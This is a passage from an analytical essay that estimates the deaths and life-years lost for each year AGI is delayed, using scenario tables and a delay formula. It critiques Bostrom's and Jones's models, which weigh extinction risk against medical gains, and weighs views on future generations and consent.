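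Australian sites can start giving patients a drug about twice as fast as American ones, according to Teslo's informal interviews with industry leaders. OpenAI cites an estimate that AI tools could cut the time drugs spend in trials by more than 20%, or about a year and a half out of seven. Perrigo (2026), in *AI Could Reshape Clinical Trials*, describes Formation Bio, a company that already uses AI to speed up trials. Governments that adopted these reforms now would help patients whether or not AGI arrived, and any drugs AGI later discovered would also get through trials faster.

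### Manufacture and delivery

An approved treatment still has to reach patients. Factories can make most pills cheaply in huge quantities, but CAR-T therapy costs more than $400,000 because technicians have to prepare each patient's cells separately. Javorsky thinks AI could help reduce such costs. She is less hopeful about new antibiotics, which lose money because doctors save them for infections that nothing else can treat.

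Amodei is more optimistic about delivery. He argues that medicines, unlike many other technologies, generally reach people once they exist, and guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could spread to even the poorest countries in 5 to 10 years. COVID-19 vaccines fit this view, but only a fifth of eligible patients have had hepatitis C pills after about a decade. His argument that AI could invent treatments that are easier to deliver is more convincing. A malaria vaccine that people need only once would require far less organisation than drugs they take for every infection. Scientists might also use gene drives, genetic changes that spread through wild populations, to wipe out the mosquitoes that carry the disease. That would require a few decisions instead of millions of clinic visits, though governments would have to agree to them.

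### Three scenarios for the lag

The lag is the time from the arrival of AGI until half of the people worldwide who could benefit from a typical new treatment receive it. The figures in the table are judgements.

| Stage | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery, laboratory work and animal tests | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
| Human trials and review, including failed attempts | 3 years | 6 years | 12 years |
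| **AGI to first approval** | **4 years** | **8 years** | **15 years** |
| Manufacture and spread to half of patients | 4 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| **AGI to wide benefit** | **8 years** | **18 years** | **35 years** |

The fast scenario, which follows Amodei, assumes that AGI needs three attempts in human trials, each lasting a year, and that governments deliver the results with some of the urgency they showed during the pandemic. This is plausible for vaccines, infections and some genetic diseases, where researchers can see quickly whether a treatment works. For most other conditions, it would require major reforms and very effective drugs.

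In the middle scenario, trials take half as long as they do now, so trials and review together take 4.5 years. Failed first attempts add an average of 1.5 years. Treatments then spread at the quicker end of the usual range. This scenario seems the most likely for heart disease, diabetes and many cancers. Trey Ideker, who leads a US government-funded cancer programme, has a broadly similar view of the science. He told Fortune (2025) that AI and big data could make a "massive dent" in cancer within eight years, but that AI alone would not solve it.

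In the slow scenario, trials keep their present length. The first candidate fails after four years, the second takes the full eight, and health services then adopt the treatment as slowly as they have adopted many others. Preventive drugs for dementia could easily take this long, and so could treatments for ageing if no reliable surrogate endpoint emerges. People in rich countries might benefit soon after the first approval in any of the three scenarios, so their lag could be closer to 4, 8 or 15 years.

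## Calculating the lives lost to a year's delay

The earlier estimates of deaths, baseline progress and AGI's effect on medicine combine into a short formula:

postponed deaths lost to a delay ≈ *d* × *p* × *D* × *s* × *u*.

The delay lasts *d* years, and *p* (the pass-through) is the share of the delay that becomes a delay in medical benefit. *D* is the number of people who die each year, and *s* is the share of those deaths that AGI-era medicine (treatments that AGI helps to develop) would postpone. Other progress would postpone some of the same deaths anyway, and *u* is the share of them that it would not yet be able to postpone when AGI's treatments arrive.

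Suppose that 60 million people die each year, that AGI-era medicine would postpone half of those deaths, and that other progress would already have postponed a fifth of those. If delaying AGI by a year delays this medicine by a full year, the delay prevents the postponement of 60 million × 0.5 × 0.8 = 24 million deaths. If each of those people would have lived another ten years, the total loss is 240 million years of life.

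These are round numbers that illustrate the method, and some could be badly wrong. Postponing half of all deaths is a lot to expect. *Public health round-up* reports a World Health Organization estimate that non-communicable diseases caused 74% of deaths in 2023, so AGI-era medicine would have to postpone two-thirds of those deaths to reach half of the total without postponing deaths from other causes. The assumption of ten added years is more cautious, because the Gompertz formula gives almost 15 when medicine postpones two deaths in five, although people would spend some of those years in poor health.

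### Where the formula comes from

New treatments spread gradually, so suppose AGI-era medicine takes a few years to reach its full effect of 24 million postponed deaths a year and then stays there. A one-year delay makes the whole rise happen one year later.

| Year | Deaths postponed, AGI on time (millions) | Deaths postponed, AGI a year late (millions) | Difference (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
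| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 3 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| 5 | 24 | 18 | 6 |
| 6 | 24 | 24 | 0 |
| **Total** | **84** | **60** | **24** |

The total difference is 24 million, which is one year at the full effect. It would be the same if the treatments took 20 years to spread, or if they spread quickly at first and slowly later. In symbols, let *b*(*t*) be the number of deaths postponed in year *t*, rising from zero to a steady level *P*. Moving the curve later by *d* × *p* years loses

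∫ [*b*(*t*) − *b*(*t* − *dp*)] d*t* = *P* × *dp*,

and *P* is *D* × *s* × *u*. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, uses the same geometry to value a small advance or delay in all human progress. The change is roughly the final height of the curve minus its present height, multiplied by the length of the shift, whatever the curve does in between.

The formula counts every postponed death, so a person whom medicine saves from cancer at 70 and from a stroke at 80 counts twice.

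It also works only for fairly short delays. If ordinary research would have found a cure 20 years after AGI did, each of the first 20 years of delay adds a year's worth of deaths from that disease, and further delay adds none. For a long delay, *u* has to fall as other progress catches up.

Finally, the formula leaves out the danger from AGI. In Ord's framework, the answer reverses if advancing progress also brings humanity's end forward by the same amount, because a year's delay then adds a year at today's quality of life and takes nothing away later. The risk of catastrophe therefore needs a separate calculation.

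### Why a long lag does not reduce the total

If the number of deaths each year is constant, a year's delay in AGI leads to the same number of lives lost even if cures take decades to reach patients.

If we set other progress aside for now, a longer lag between AGI and its treatments postpones the loss from a year's delay but doesn't reduce it. If AGI arrives in 2030 and its treatments reach everyone eight years later, a year's delay moves the treatments from 2038 to 2039, and 30 million people who die in 2038 miss them. If the lag is 35 years, the same delay moves the treatments from 2065 to 2066, and 30 million people who die in 2065 miss them.

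The lag does change who is lost. Someone who dies at 75 in 2065 is in their mid-thirties now. The 160,000 or so people who die today would die regardless of any decision about AGI, so anyone who quotes the daily death toll as the loss from each day's delay is counting the wrong people, even when the number is about right. On the existing-people view, a long lag somewhat reduces the loss, because people who die in 2065 before the age of about 39 have not been born yet.

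A long lag also leaves more time for other progress to reduce the disease burden. At the midpoints of the earlier estimates, that progress removes about 13% of today's burden by 2035 and 32% by 2050. If those percentages apply equally to the deaths that AGI-era medicine could postpone, a year's delay means 26 million fewer postponed deaths for treatments that would have arrived in 2035, and 20 million fewer for treatments that would have arrived in 2050.

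But yearly deaths will probably rise. Global Burden of Disease researchers forecast 91 million deaths in 2050, which already allows for ordinary medical progress. If genetics and specialised AI prevented another 6% of those deaths, and AGI-era medicine could postpone half of the rest, a year's delay would mean about 43 million lives lost. So an ageing population could raise the number of deaths by more than medical progress without AGI lowers it. Most of the additional deaths would be among old people, who would each gain fewer years from having their deaths postponed.

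### What remains for AGI

The table sorts the burden of disease by the least advanced means that could remove each part of it. The comparison date is 2050, which is about when AGI-era treatments would be in wide use if AGI arrived in the early 2030s and the middle scenario's 18-year lag proved right. All figures are in millions of DALYs a year and assume the population size and age distribution of 2023.

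| Disease group | Burden, 2023 | Existing treatments and prevention | Conventional research | Genetics | Specialised AI and today's models | Left over | Part AGI might remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infections, maternal, newborn and nutritional conditions | 680 | 250 | 40 | 0 | 20 | 370 | 150 |
| Cardiovascular disease | 420 | 130 | 60 | 20 | 20 | 190 | 110 |
| Cancer | 280 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 200 | 120 |
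| Other non-communicable diseases | 1,100 | 40 | 40 | 30 | 50 | 940 | 470 |
| Injuries | 320 | 90 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 220 | 40 |
| **All causes** | **2,800** | **540** | **170** | **60** | **110** | **1,920** | **890** |

Each column includes only what the columns to its left have not removed, which avoids double counting. For example, if a cheap statin would prevent a heart attack, that heart attack counts under existing treatments, even though a gene edit or a new drug might also prevent it. Changing the order would change how much is counted in each of the other columns but leave the same amount for AGI.

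The figures are the midpoints of the earlier ranges, rounded to the nearest ten million. The split between existing treatments and conventional research is based on the earlier estimate that new drugs supply about a quarter of conventional medicine's gains, and its details are guesses. About 2,300 million DALYs would be left over with the low baseline, and about 1,500 million with the high one.

The last column assumes that AGI-era medicine could remove only part of what is left: 60% of the remaining heart disease and cancer, half of the other non-communicable diseases, 40% of the infections and related conditions, and 20% of the injuries. The percentage is lower for infections because many of the remaining patients will lack a working clinic rather than a drug, and lower still for injuries because medicine does little to prevent accidents such as car crashes. Overall, this comes to 46% of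 what is left, about what conventional medicine might achieve in 50 to 100 years at its present pace. Nobody has good evidence for these percentages.

Heart disease and cancer, which AI executives mention most often, make up only a fifth of what is left over, while other non-communicable diseases, such as depression and back pain, make up half. Advocates of rushing to AGI would therefore have a stronger argument if they talked about disabling illness rather than heart disease or cancer.

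The next table repeats the calculation for deaths by age, in millions a year. It applies the same percentages to a rough mix of causes at each age.

| Age at death | Deaths, 2023 | Existing treatments and prevention | Conventional research | Genetics | Specialised AI and today's models | Left over | Part AGI might postpone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 | 4.8 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 1 |
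| 5–49 | 8.7 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 5.6 | 2 |
| 50–69 | 14.5 | 3.1 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 9.3 | 5 |
| 70 and over | 32.0 | 6.2 | 2.3 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 21.5 | 11 |
| **All ages** | **60.0** | **13.6** | **3.8** | **1.3** | **2.2** | **39.1** | **19** |

With full pass-through, a year's delay would therefore mean failing to postpone about 19 million deaths, instead of the illustrative 24 million. The estimate is lower mainly because it allows for other progress up to 2050. More than half of the 19 million people are over 70. Only about a million are young children, since existing treatments could save many of the other children who would die.

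The 890 million DALYs in the previous table aren't comparable to the 240 million years of life in the illustration, because DALYs also count illness and don't account for competing causes of death.

### Pass-through

Nobody has measured the pass-through for AI and medicine, but there are several reasons to expect it to be less than 100%.

Ordinary research continues during the delay. Suppose that a cure needs another 40 years of research at the ordinary pace, and that AGI would make research ten times as fast. If AGI arrived today, the cure would take four years. If AGI arrived a year from now, scientists would have done one year of the work by then, and the other 39 would take 3.9 years. The cure would arrive after 4.9 years, so a year's delay in AGI would delay it by only 0.9 years. In general, if AGI multiplies the speed of research by *k*, then

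pass-through = 1 − 1/*k*.

| AGI makes research faster by a factor of | Pass-through |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 33% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 80% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 25 | 96% |

If AGI would speed up medicine only slightly, then little of a delay to AGI would pass through to medicine. The pass-through depends on how much faster research would go with AGI than with the tools scientists would have without it. Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues reviewed the literature in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) and concluded that general-purpose AI could already make biomedical research about twice as fast. They put the upper limit for future systems at 25 times for physical tasks and 100 times for cognitive ones. Going from twice to 25 times as fast is a 12.5-fold gain, which implies a pass-through of 92%. But the eight senior biomedical researchers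 they consulted doubted that AI would greatly speed up the design and running of experiments. If AGI only doubled the present speed, the pass-through would be 50%.

This reasoning works only if scientists are already making progress towards the cure. If a cure depends on an idea that nobody would have without AGI, a year of ordinary research brings it no closer, and delaying AGI by a year delays the cure by a full year. The formula doesn't count ordinary research twice, because *u* removes the deaths that other progress would already have postponed, while the pass-through reflects partial progress on unfinished cures.

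Queues would lower the pass-through further. If AGI produced drug candidates faster than hospitals could test them, a candidate might wait two years for a trial. If AGI had invented the same drug a year later, its trial could still have started on the same day. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) makes the general point that when only some kinds of progress move ahead, the rest may hold them back. AI could easily get ahead of trials, regulators and factories, and a delay would give all three time to expand.

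*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), by the economist Li Gan, offers an analogy from outside medicine. In one scenario in its model of AI development, a company puts all its computing power into safety research for 7.5 months, then returns to its original development path. The delay takes up an eighth of a five-year period, but customers lose only 4.1% of the value they would have received over that period. The company's stock of chips keeps growing during the delay, so it can later do the planned research with a smaller share of them and use the rest for other purposes. Hospitals and laboratories might catch up in a similar way if they kept building capacity during a delay. However, the result depends on computing power continuing to grow, which a cap on chips would prevent.

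The closest available estimate covers science as a whole, not medicine alone. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2023), Matt Clancy of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy models a one-year pause in all scientific research. He starts from a rise in global life expectancy of 0.338 years per year over several decades and credits about 56% of it to science, directly or indirectly. On that assumption, a year without science would eventually make people lose 56% of a year's gain in life expectancy, or 0.19 years per person.

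By Clancy's figures, if later research never made up for a lost year of ordinary science, the 60 million people who die in each subsequent year would together lose about 11 million years of life. After 21 years, the total would match the 240 million years of life lost to a one-year delay in AGI in the illustration. A year of AGI-era medicine would therefore be very valuable, but not incomparably more valuable than a year of ordinary science.

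Delaying AGI by a year could also delay medicine by more than a year. Bostrom warns that attempts to slow AI might produce rules that hold back useful applications without reducing the real dangers, or might set off a recession. He also notes that if chips and algorithms kept improving during a pause, AI might leap ahead when it ended. Patients would then recover some of the lost time, but the leap could be more dangerous than steady progress.

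For cures that need new science, a pass-through of 50% to 100% seems most plausible. Multiplying the 19 million in the age table by that range gives roughly 10 to 19 million postponed deaths for each year of delay.

### Changing one input at a time

The next table starts from the illustrative 24 million and changes one input in each row.

| Input | Illustrative value | Low value | Deaths lost at low value | High value | Deaths lost at high value |
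|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths per year | 60 million | 55 million | 22 million | 91 million | 36 million |
| Share that AGI-era medicine would postpone | 50% | 10% | 5 million | 90% | 43 million |
| Share of these that other progress would not have postponed | 80% | 53% | 16 million | 94% | 28 million |
| Pass-through | 100% | 33% | 8 million | 120% | 29 million |

The low figure for yearly deaths leaves out injuries, and the high one is the forecast for 2050. That forecast already allows for ordinary progress, so anyone who uses it should also raise the share that other progress has not reached. Doing so gives the earlier figure of 43 million. The values for other progress come from the high baseline for 2050 and the low baseline for 2035.

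The power of AGI-era medicine affects the result most and has the least evidence behind it. Setting every input to its low value gives just under 1 million postponed deaths for each year of delay, and using the high values gives about 92 million. Neither combination is likely, but the range is wide enough that a single figure is misleading without its assumptions. The number of years each person gains is also uncertain, and the illustrative loss rises from 120 million years of life at five years per postponed death to 360 million at 15.

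Bostrom's model of when to launch AGI uses more extreme inputs. Death rates stay constant until the launch, with no baseline progress, and then fall by 97% at once. He also sets everyone's death rate at 1/40, or 2.5% a year, which gives each person a life expectancy of 40 more years. With 8.1 billion people, that would mean about 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number. Actual death rates are low for most people now and rise as they age, so a person with 40 years left is very unlikely to die next year. The model therefore overstates the lives lost to a short delay by the same factor, even if AGI really could abolish nearly all deaths on arrival. The error shrinks for delays of several decades, because by then many of today's young people would be old.

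### Rejuvenation

Rejuvenation would change the result far more than any cure. If each of the 24 million people in the illustration missed 1,400 years of life instead of ten, a year's delay would mean losing about 34 billion years of life instead of 240 million. Even a small chance of rejuvenation matters far more to the calculation than disagreements about cancer trials or hepatitis clinics. A 1% chance that AGI would bring full rejuvenation adds 14 years to the expected loss per death, more than all the ordinary cures together contribute. At 10%, the expected loss is 149 years per death, and rejuvenation accounts for 94% of it.

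The result depends on how complete the rejuvenation is. If AGI could stop ageing but not reverse it, a 70-year-old might gain about 50 years, and a 1% chance of that adds only half a year to the expected loss. Gaining the full 1,400 years also depends on the treatment reaching everybody, and on death rates then staying low over the next thousand years despite any wars, accidents and new diseases.

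The loss from a delay also depends on how soon other research could achieve the same result. Researchers are already testing cell reprogramming in patients without the help of AGI. If they achieved full rejuvenation before AGI could have delivered it, no one would lose these extra years because of a delay in AGI. If they would have needed until 2100, and AGI would have delivered it in 2050, each year of delay would deprive the people who died in that year of centuries of life.

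## How much extinction risk the medical gain could justify

If people care only about how long they can expect to live, even a small medical gain can justify some risk of extinction. Suppose they have *L*₀ years left on average without AGI and would have *L*₁ with it, and that launching AGI has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once. Launching then gives them (1 − *x*) × *L*₁ years on average, which is more than *L*₀ if

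*x* < 1 − *L*₀/*L*₁.

Bostrom starts from this rule, which is the source of his 97% threshold.

| Years left without AGI | Years left with AGI | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1,400 | 97% |
| 40 | 60 | 33% |
| 45 | 50 | 10% |

The 97% depends on full rejuvenation, and the 33% comes from Bostrom's more modest case, in which AGI adds only 20 years. If ordinary medicine has already added five years, roughly what forecasters expect by 2050, and AGI adds five more, the threshold is 10%. If AGI instead halved all remaining death rates, it would add about eight years and the threshold would be 15%.

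A 10% chance of killing everyone still seems a lot to accept for five extra years. The rule permits it because it treats a 10% chance of losing 50 years as exactly offsetting a gain of five. It also compares only two options, AGI now or never. For people who can wait, a safer launch later may be better than either.

### When to stop waiting

In Bostrom's timing model, safety research lowers the risk of a catastrophic launch, *x*, at a steady rate *r* while people wait. Everyone has the same yearly death rate, *h*, before AGI and a much lower one, *m*, after a successful launch. These rates never change with age, so life expectancy is 1/*h* before the launch and 1/*m* after it.

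Waiting one more year changes a person's expected years of life in three ways:

- The risk falls by *rx*, which adds *rx*/*m* years.
- The person lives through the year before the launch, which adds one year.
- The person may die during the year, with probability *h*, and miss a launch worth (1 − *x*)/*m* years.

Waiting is worthwhile as long as the gains exceed the loss. They are equal when *rx*/*m* + 1 = *h*(1 − *x*)/*m*, and solving for *x* gives the risk at which to launch:

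*x*\* = (*h* − *m*)/(*h* + *r*).

Without any safety progress, *r* is zero and the formula becomes 1 − *m*/*h*, which is the now-or-never rule again.

Bostrom sets *h* at 1/40, or 2.5%, and *m* at 1/1,400, or 0.07%. If the risk falls by 10% a year, *r* is 0.105 (slightly more than 0.1 because the model compounds continuously) and the threshold is about 19%. People who face a 20% risk should therefore wait eight months, and people who face a 50% risk should wait about nine years. The best wait is shorter if safety research is very fast, because most of the work is soon done, and there is often no reason to wait if it is very slow. For a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, his formula gives a wait of 31 years, but he prints 14.3, which seems to be a slip.

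### Correcting the death rate

Bostrom's model overstates the harm of waiting because it assumes an annual death rate of 2.5%, more than three times the actual rate of about 0.7%. With the actual rate, and risk still falling by 10% a year, the extinction risk above which waiting is better drops from 19% to about 6%. If the risk starts at 20%, the best wait grows from eight months to 12 years.

Keeping the rate at 0.7% for every future year would be a mistake in the other direction, because the existing-people view counts a fixed group whose members age during the wait, with no newborns to keep the average age down. A rough calculation from the world's present age mix and death rates puts the group's death rate at about 0.7% now, 0.9% in ten years and 1.3% in twenty, a rise of about 3% a year. The launch rule still holds if *h* is the group's death rate at the time of the decision. From a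 starting risk of 20%, the best wait is then about nine years, by which time the risk has fallen to 7.5%.

| Starting risk | Yearly fall in risk | Best wait, Bostrom's death rate | Best wait, ageing population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | None | None |
| 20% | 1% | None | None |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 9 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 4.3 years |
| 50% | 1% | None | 10 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9 years | 16 years |
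| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 5.5 years |

The correction matters most at middling risks, where it changes Bostrom's recommendation from launching almost at once to waiting about a decade. It doesn't overturn his general finding, because a low risk still favours an immediate launch and none of these waits is longer than 16 years.

A slow rollout of treatments would strengthen the case for haste. If treatments took 18 years to reach people, as in the middle lag scenario, the best delay when the extinction risk starts at 20% would shrink from nine years to between five and six. People still waiting when the treatments arrived would be older and have a higher death rate, so more of them would die untreated with each further year of delay.

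If AGI brought ordinary cures instead of rejuvenation, there would be much less reason to hurry. Even with Bostrom's death rate of 2.5%, if life expectancy after AGI were 60 years instead of 1,400, the risk threshold would fall from 19% to 6%, and with a starting risk of 20%, the wait would lengthen to 11 years.

Under the existing-people view, the best launch date also changes as time passes. After nine years of waiting, about a billion people would be alive who are not alive now. Including them would lower the average death rate, so a decision-maker who counted them would want to wait until about year 12. Bostrom worries about a similar problem, in which the people in charge are always young and healthy enough to prefer waiting, so they put off the launch indefinitely. In this model the delay eventually ends, because the risk keeps falling.

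### The break-even risk for one year

The medical cost of a year's delay can also be converted directly into a risk of extinction. The illustrative inputs to the delay formula gave a loss of 24 million postponed deaths. Extinction would kill about 8.1 billion people, so the break-even risk is

24 million / 8.1 billion ≈ 0.3%.

By this count, bringing AGI forward by a year is justified only if it adds less than 0.3 percentage points to the probability of extinction. With the more careful estimate of 10 to 19 million postponed deaths, the limit is 0.12 to 0.23 percentage points.

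Counting years of life gives a lower figure. The illustrative delay would lose 240 million years of life, at ten years per postponed death. Extinction would take about 40 years from each of 8.1 billion people, or 324 billion years in total. The break-even risk is then 0.07 percentage points, about one in 1,350.

Rejuvenation raises this second figure only to 0.3%, the same break-even risk given by counting deaths. If AGI would bring rejuvenation, each person whose death it would have postponed loses about 1,400 years of life when it is delayed, and each person killed by extinction loses about the same. A year's delay then loses about 34 billion years of life in total. Dividing that by 324 billion would give a break-even risk of 10%, but the 324 billion leaves out the years that rejuvenation would have given the people killed by extinction.

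| Chance that AGI brings full rejuvenation | Years lost per person who dies waiting | Years lost per person in an extinction | Break-even risk per year of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 40 | 0.07% |
| 1% | 24 | 54 | 0.13% |
| 10% | 149 | 176 | 0.25% |
| 100% | 1,400 | 1,400 | 0.30% |

Rejuvenation can therefore raise the break-even risk about fourfold here, but it cannot justify a 10% risk of extinction to get AGI one year sooner. If AGI prevented nearly all deaths instead of 24 million a year, the limit would rise to about 0.7 percentage points, the share of people who die annually.

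These limits are small compared with the risks in Bostrom's examples. If the danger is 20% and a year of safety work removes a tenth of it, launching a year early adds two percentage points of risk, almost seven times the 0.3-point limit. If each further year also removed a tenth of the remaining danger, waiting would stop being worthwhile on this count only when the danger had fallen to about 3%. But if an extra year made AGI almost no safer, going ahead could be justified even under the 0.07-point limit.

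### Discounting and risk aversion

Bostrom adds several complications to his basic model. The table shows how they change the best waiting time, using his 2.5% death rate throughout. Each row includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Version of the model | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 8 months | 9.4 years | None |
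| Future years count 3% less for each year of distance | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| Life after AGI is twice as good | None | 6.7 years | None |
| People are averse to risk | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

Discounting has a large effect because most of the 1,400 years lie in the distant future. At 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only 33 years today, and Bostrom's 40 years without AGI are worth 18, so the now-or-never threshold falls from 97% to 44%. If someone were certain to live exactly 40 more years, which is closer to how people die, those years would be worth 23 and the threshold would be 29%. Anyone who relies on lives of many centuries to justify rushing to AGI must therefore value a year of life in the year 3000 nearly as much as next year.

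A better life after AGI favours an earlier launch, but only up to a point, because people would have to survive the launch to enjoy it. With 3% discounting and a risk that falls by 10% a year, waiting is better under Bostrom's formula whenever the risk is above 34%, even for an infinitely good future.

To model risk aversion, Bostrom assumes that each additional year of life is worth somewhat less than the one before. He notes that few people would accept a coin toss that doubled their remaining lifespan on heads and killed them on tails. He bases the size of this effect on studies of how people value length of life. At the size he mainly uses, a person would refuse that coin toss but accept one that multiplied their remaining life by a little over two and a half. Many people would refuse that as well, so the model may still understate their caution. Even with this much caution, if the risk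 starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch AGI in the model is when the chance of killing everyone has fallen to 21%.

### Faster safety research and better medicine

In a more elaborate version, safety research goes fastest just after AGI becomes available, because researchers can then study the real system. In one scenario, AGI is available immediately, and the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for three to four months, 25% for the next year, 5% for five years and 2% after that. If the initial risk is 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years, ending just as the rate drops to 5%.

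This is the basis for Bostrom's advice to hurry towards AGI and then pause. If AGI would normally take five years to arrive, safety research improves the odds by 5% a year until then, and the initial risk is 20%, the best choice in the model is to reach AGI at once and pause for 1.3 years. AGI would then launch 3.7 years earlier than it would by default. The advice depends on a burst of safety progress after AGI arrives, and on people being able to pause at that point. Bostrom gives sensible reasons to expect such a burst, but he assumes the rates of progress.

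Better medicine without AGI lengthens the best pause. Bostrom considers an extreme case in which death rates fall to 0.07% as soon as AGI becomes available but before anyone launches it. In the scenario with a 50% initial risk, the best pause then grows from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to about 15 if people discount the future at 1.5% a year instead of 3%. If near-AGI systems instead make the world more dangerous and death rates double, the best pause in the scenario with a 20% initial risk falls from 1.3 years to under seven months.

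Bostrom thinks death rates are more likely to rise suddenly than to fall suddenly, but he doesn't estimate the probability of a breakthrough from other research. The baseline reduction of 17% to 47% in the burden of disease by 2050 would make waiting less harmful, but it would fall far short of his extreme case.

He also models safety tests, which a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk. The decision-maker doesn't know that risk in advance, and launches sooner if the system passes and later if it fails. In the scenario where AGI is available immediately, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. The tests in the model are infrequent and crude, so better ones could help more.

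### Jones on wealth and longer lives

The Stanford economist Charles Jones weighs extinction against economic growth as well as health in *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024), first released as a working paper (Jones, 2023). The result depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer, which economists describe with a number, γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, without limit. If γ is 2 or more, well-being has a ceiling, however rich people become.

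In the simplest version, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year of use. Jones says he made up these risk figures for illustration. If γ is 1, people should use the AI for 40 years, until they are 55 times as rich, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should not use it at all for either value of γ.

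The difference arises because life becomes more valuable as people get richer. Someone who can already buy most of what they want would gain little from more money compared with what they would lose by dying. Jones estimates that Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, six times what they spend in a year.

In another version, people take a single risk when they adopt the AI. Growth rises from 2% to 10% a year, and the AI may also cut the death rate from 1% to 0.5%.

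| γ | Highest acceptable risk, faster growth only | Highest acceptable risk, faster growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

If γ is 3, even instant infinite wealth would justify an extinction risk of only 2.6%. Longer life could justify a higher risk because, in Jones's words, it is "in the same units" as the risk of extinction. Both are measured in years of life, and an extra year doesn't lose its value the way an extra dollar does. Of the two most common arguments for speed, the medical one is therefore much stronger than the economic one.

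Nearly all of the 26.5% to 29% comes from the halved death rate. Jones discounts the future at a net 1% a year, so a life is worth 1/(0.01 + 0.01) = 50 discounted years at a constant death rate of 1%, and 67 at a constant rate of 0.5%. That increase alone justifies a risk of 1 − 50/67 = 25% under the now-or-never rule.

But the assumption of a constant death rate exaggerates the gain, as it does in Bostrom's model. Halving a constant rate doubles life expectancy, in Jones's case from 100 years to 200, whereas halving the death rate in the Gompertz formula adds only about eight years. With the same discount rate, a rise in remaining life from 40 years to 48 justifies a risk of about 14%, which is still large but about half of what Jones reports.

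Jones also leaves out delay. He notes that it may be best to wait until people have made the AI as safe as they can, and only then use calculations like his. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, extended the model to include pauses. According to a correction in August 2025, the original code had missed the best answer in some cases, and a pause was sometimes worthwhile after all.

### Future generations

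All the break-even figures so far count only people alive today. The impersonal view also counts future people, which lowers the figures sharply. If humanity would otherwise last just another thousand years, with the present 132 million births a year and lifespans of 73 years, the people born in that time would live about 9.6 trillion years in total, 30 times as many as everyone now alive has left. Including them lowers the break-even risk per year of delay from 0.07 percentage points to 0.0024, or about one in 40,000. If humanity would last a million years, the break-even risk is about a thousand times smaller still.

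Jones finds that giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable extinction risk towards zero if AI brings only wealth, but can raise it above 90% if AI also halves death rates, because all later generations would live longer too. The higher figure depends on the assumption that people would never develop the better medicine without AI. If they would develop it anyway a few decades later, most future generations would benefit in either case, and extinction would again be the far greater loss.

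The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!* (Haggstrom), finds it indefensible that Bostrom, who made his name by stressing the importance of future generations, considers only existing people in his paper. He calls this restriction a way for Bostrom to promote haste while disclaiming responsibility for it. Bostrom has told critics that he doesn't endorse the existing-people view as a complete moral theory, but regards it as one part of a more plausible view and worth examining separately. He also points out that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on distant generations.

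That defence is fair, but even a modest concern for the future changes the results considerably. Suppose people would give up a tenth of their own expected lifespan to make humanity's survival more likely. In the ageing-population model, where the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, they would wait about 25 years instead of nine and launch at a risk of about 1.5% instead of 7.5%. Many people would count the survival of their grandchildren's world among their own interests. Bostrom discusses concern for relatives and concludes that it roughly cancels out because the young also care about the old, but he considers only relatives who are already alive.

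Matthew Barnett, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize, rejects the impersonal case for delay. He argues that if AIs replaced humanity, civilisation would continue, and the AIs might have lives as valuable as ours. A strict utilitarian, who cares about well-being regardless of species, would then have no general reason to prefer a human future. He thinks the usual case for delay depends on an unstated preference for our own species. He accepts that extinction would be a disaster for the people alive at the time, but thinks their interests mostly favour speed, because they need the medicine soon.

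This reply has force against anyone who claims to be impartial between species. It assumes, however, that AIs can have well-being, and a utilitarian would see no value in a civilisation of machines that feel nothing. Barnett answers that nobody knows whether an AI civilisation would be better or worse than ours, so we should not assume it would be worse. But that uncertainty is no reason to hurry, since people who wait can still build AIs later, perhaps when they understand much better whether AIs can suffer or enjoy their lives.

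Barnett also objects that if potential future people count equally, there could be so many of them that the billions now alive would barely matter. He would reject such a theory even if he thought AI was more dangerous. One can share his discomfort and still give future people some weight. If each life-year in the next thousand years counts a tenth as much as a year of life for someone alive now, and later centuries count for nothing, the break-even risk is 0.019 percentage points, a quarter of the figure for existing people alone. Barnett concedes that his case for speed depends largely on the risk being low.

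### Consent

The comparison with surgery leaves out that a surgeon asks the patient first. Haggstrom complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree, though not everyone, because requiring unanimity would amount to a ban. He also doubts that people's real preferences resemble those in the model. He expects that most people, if asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, would reject the whole idea rather than answer 20% or even 1%.

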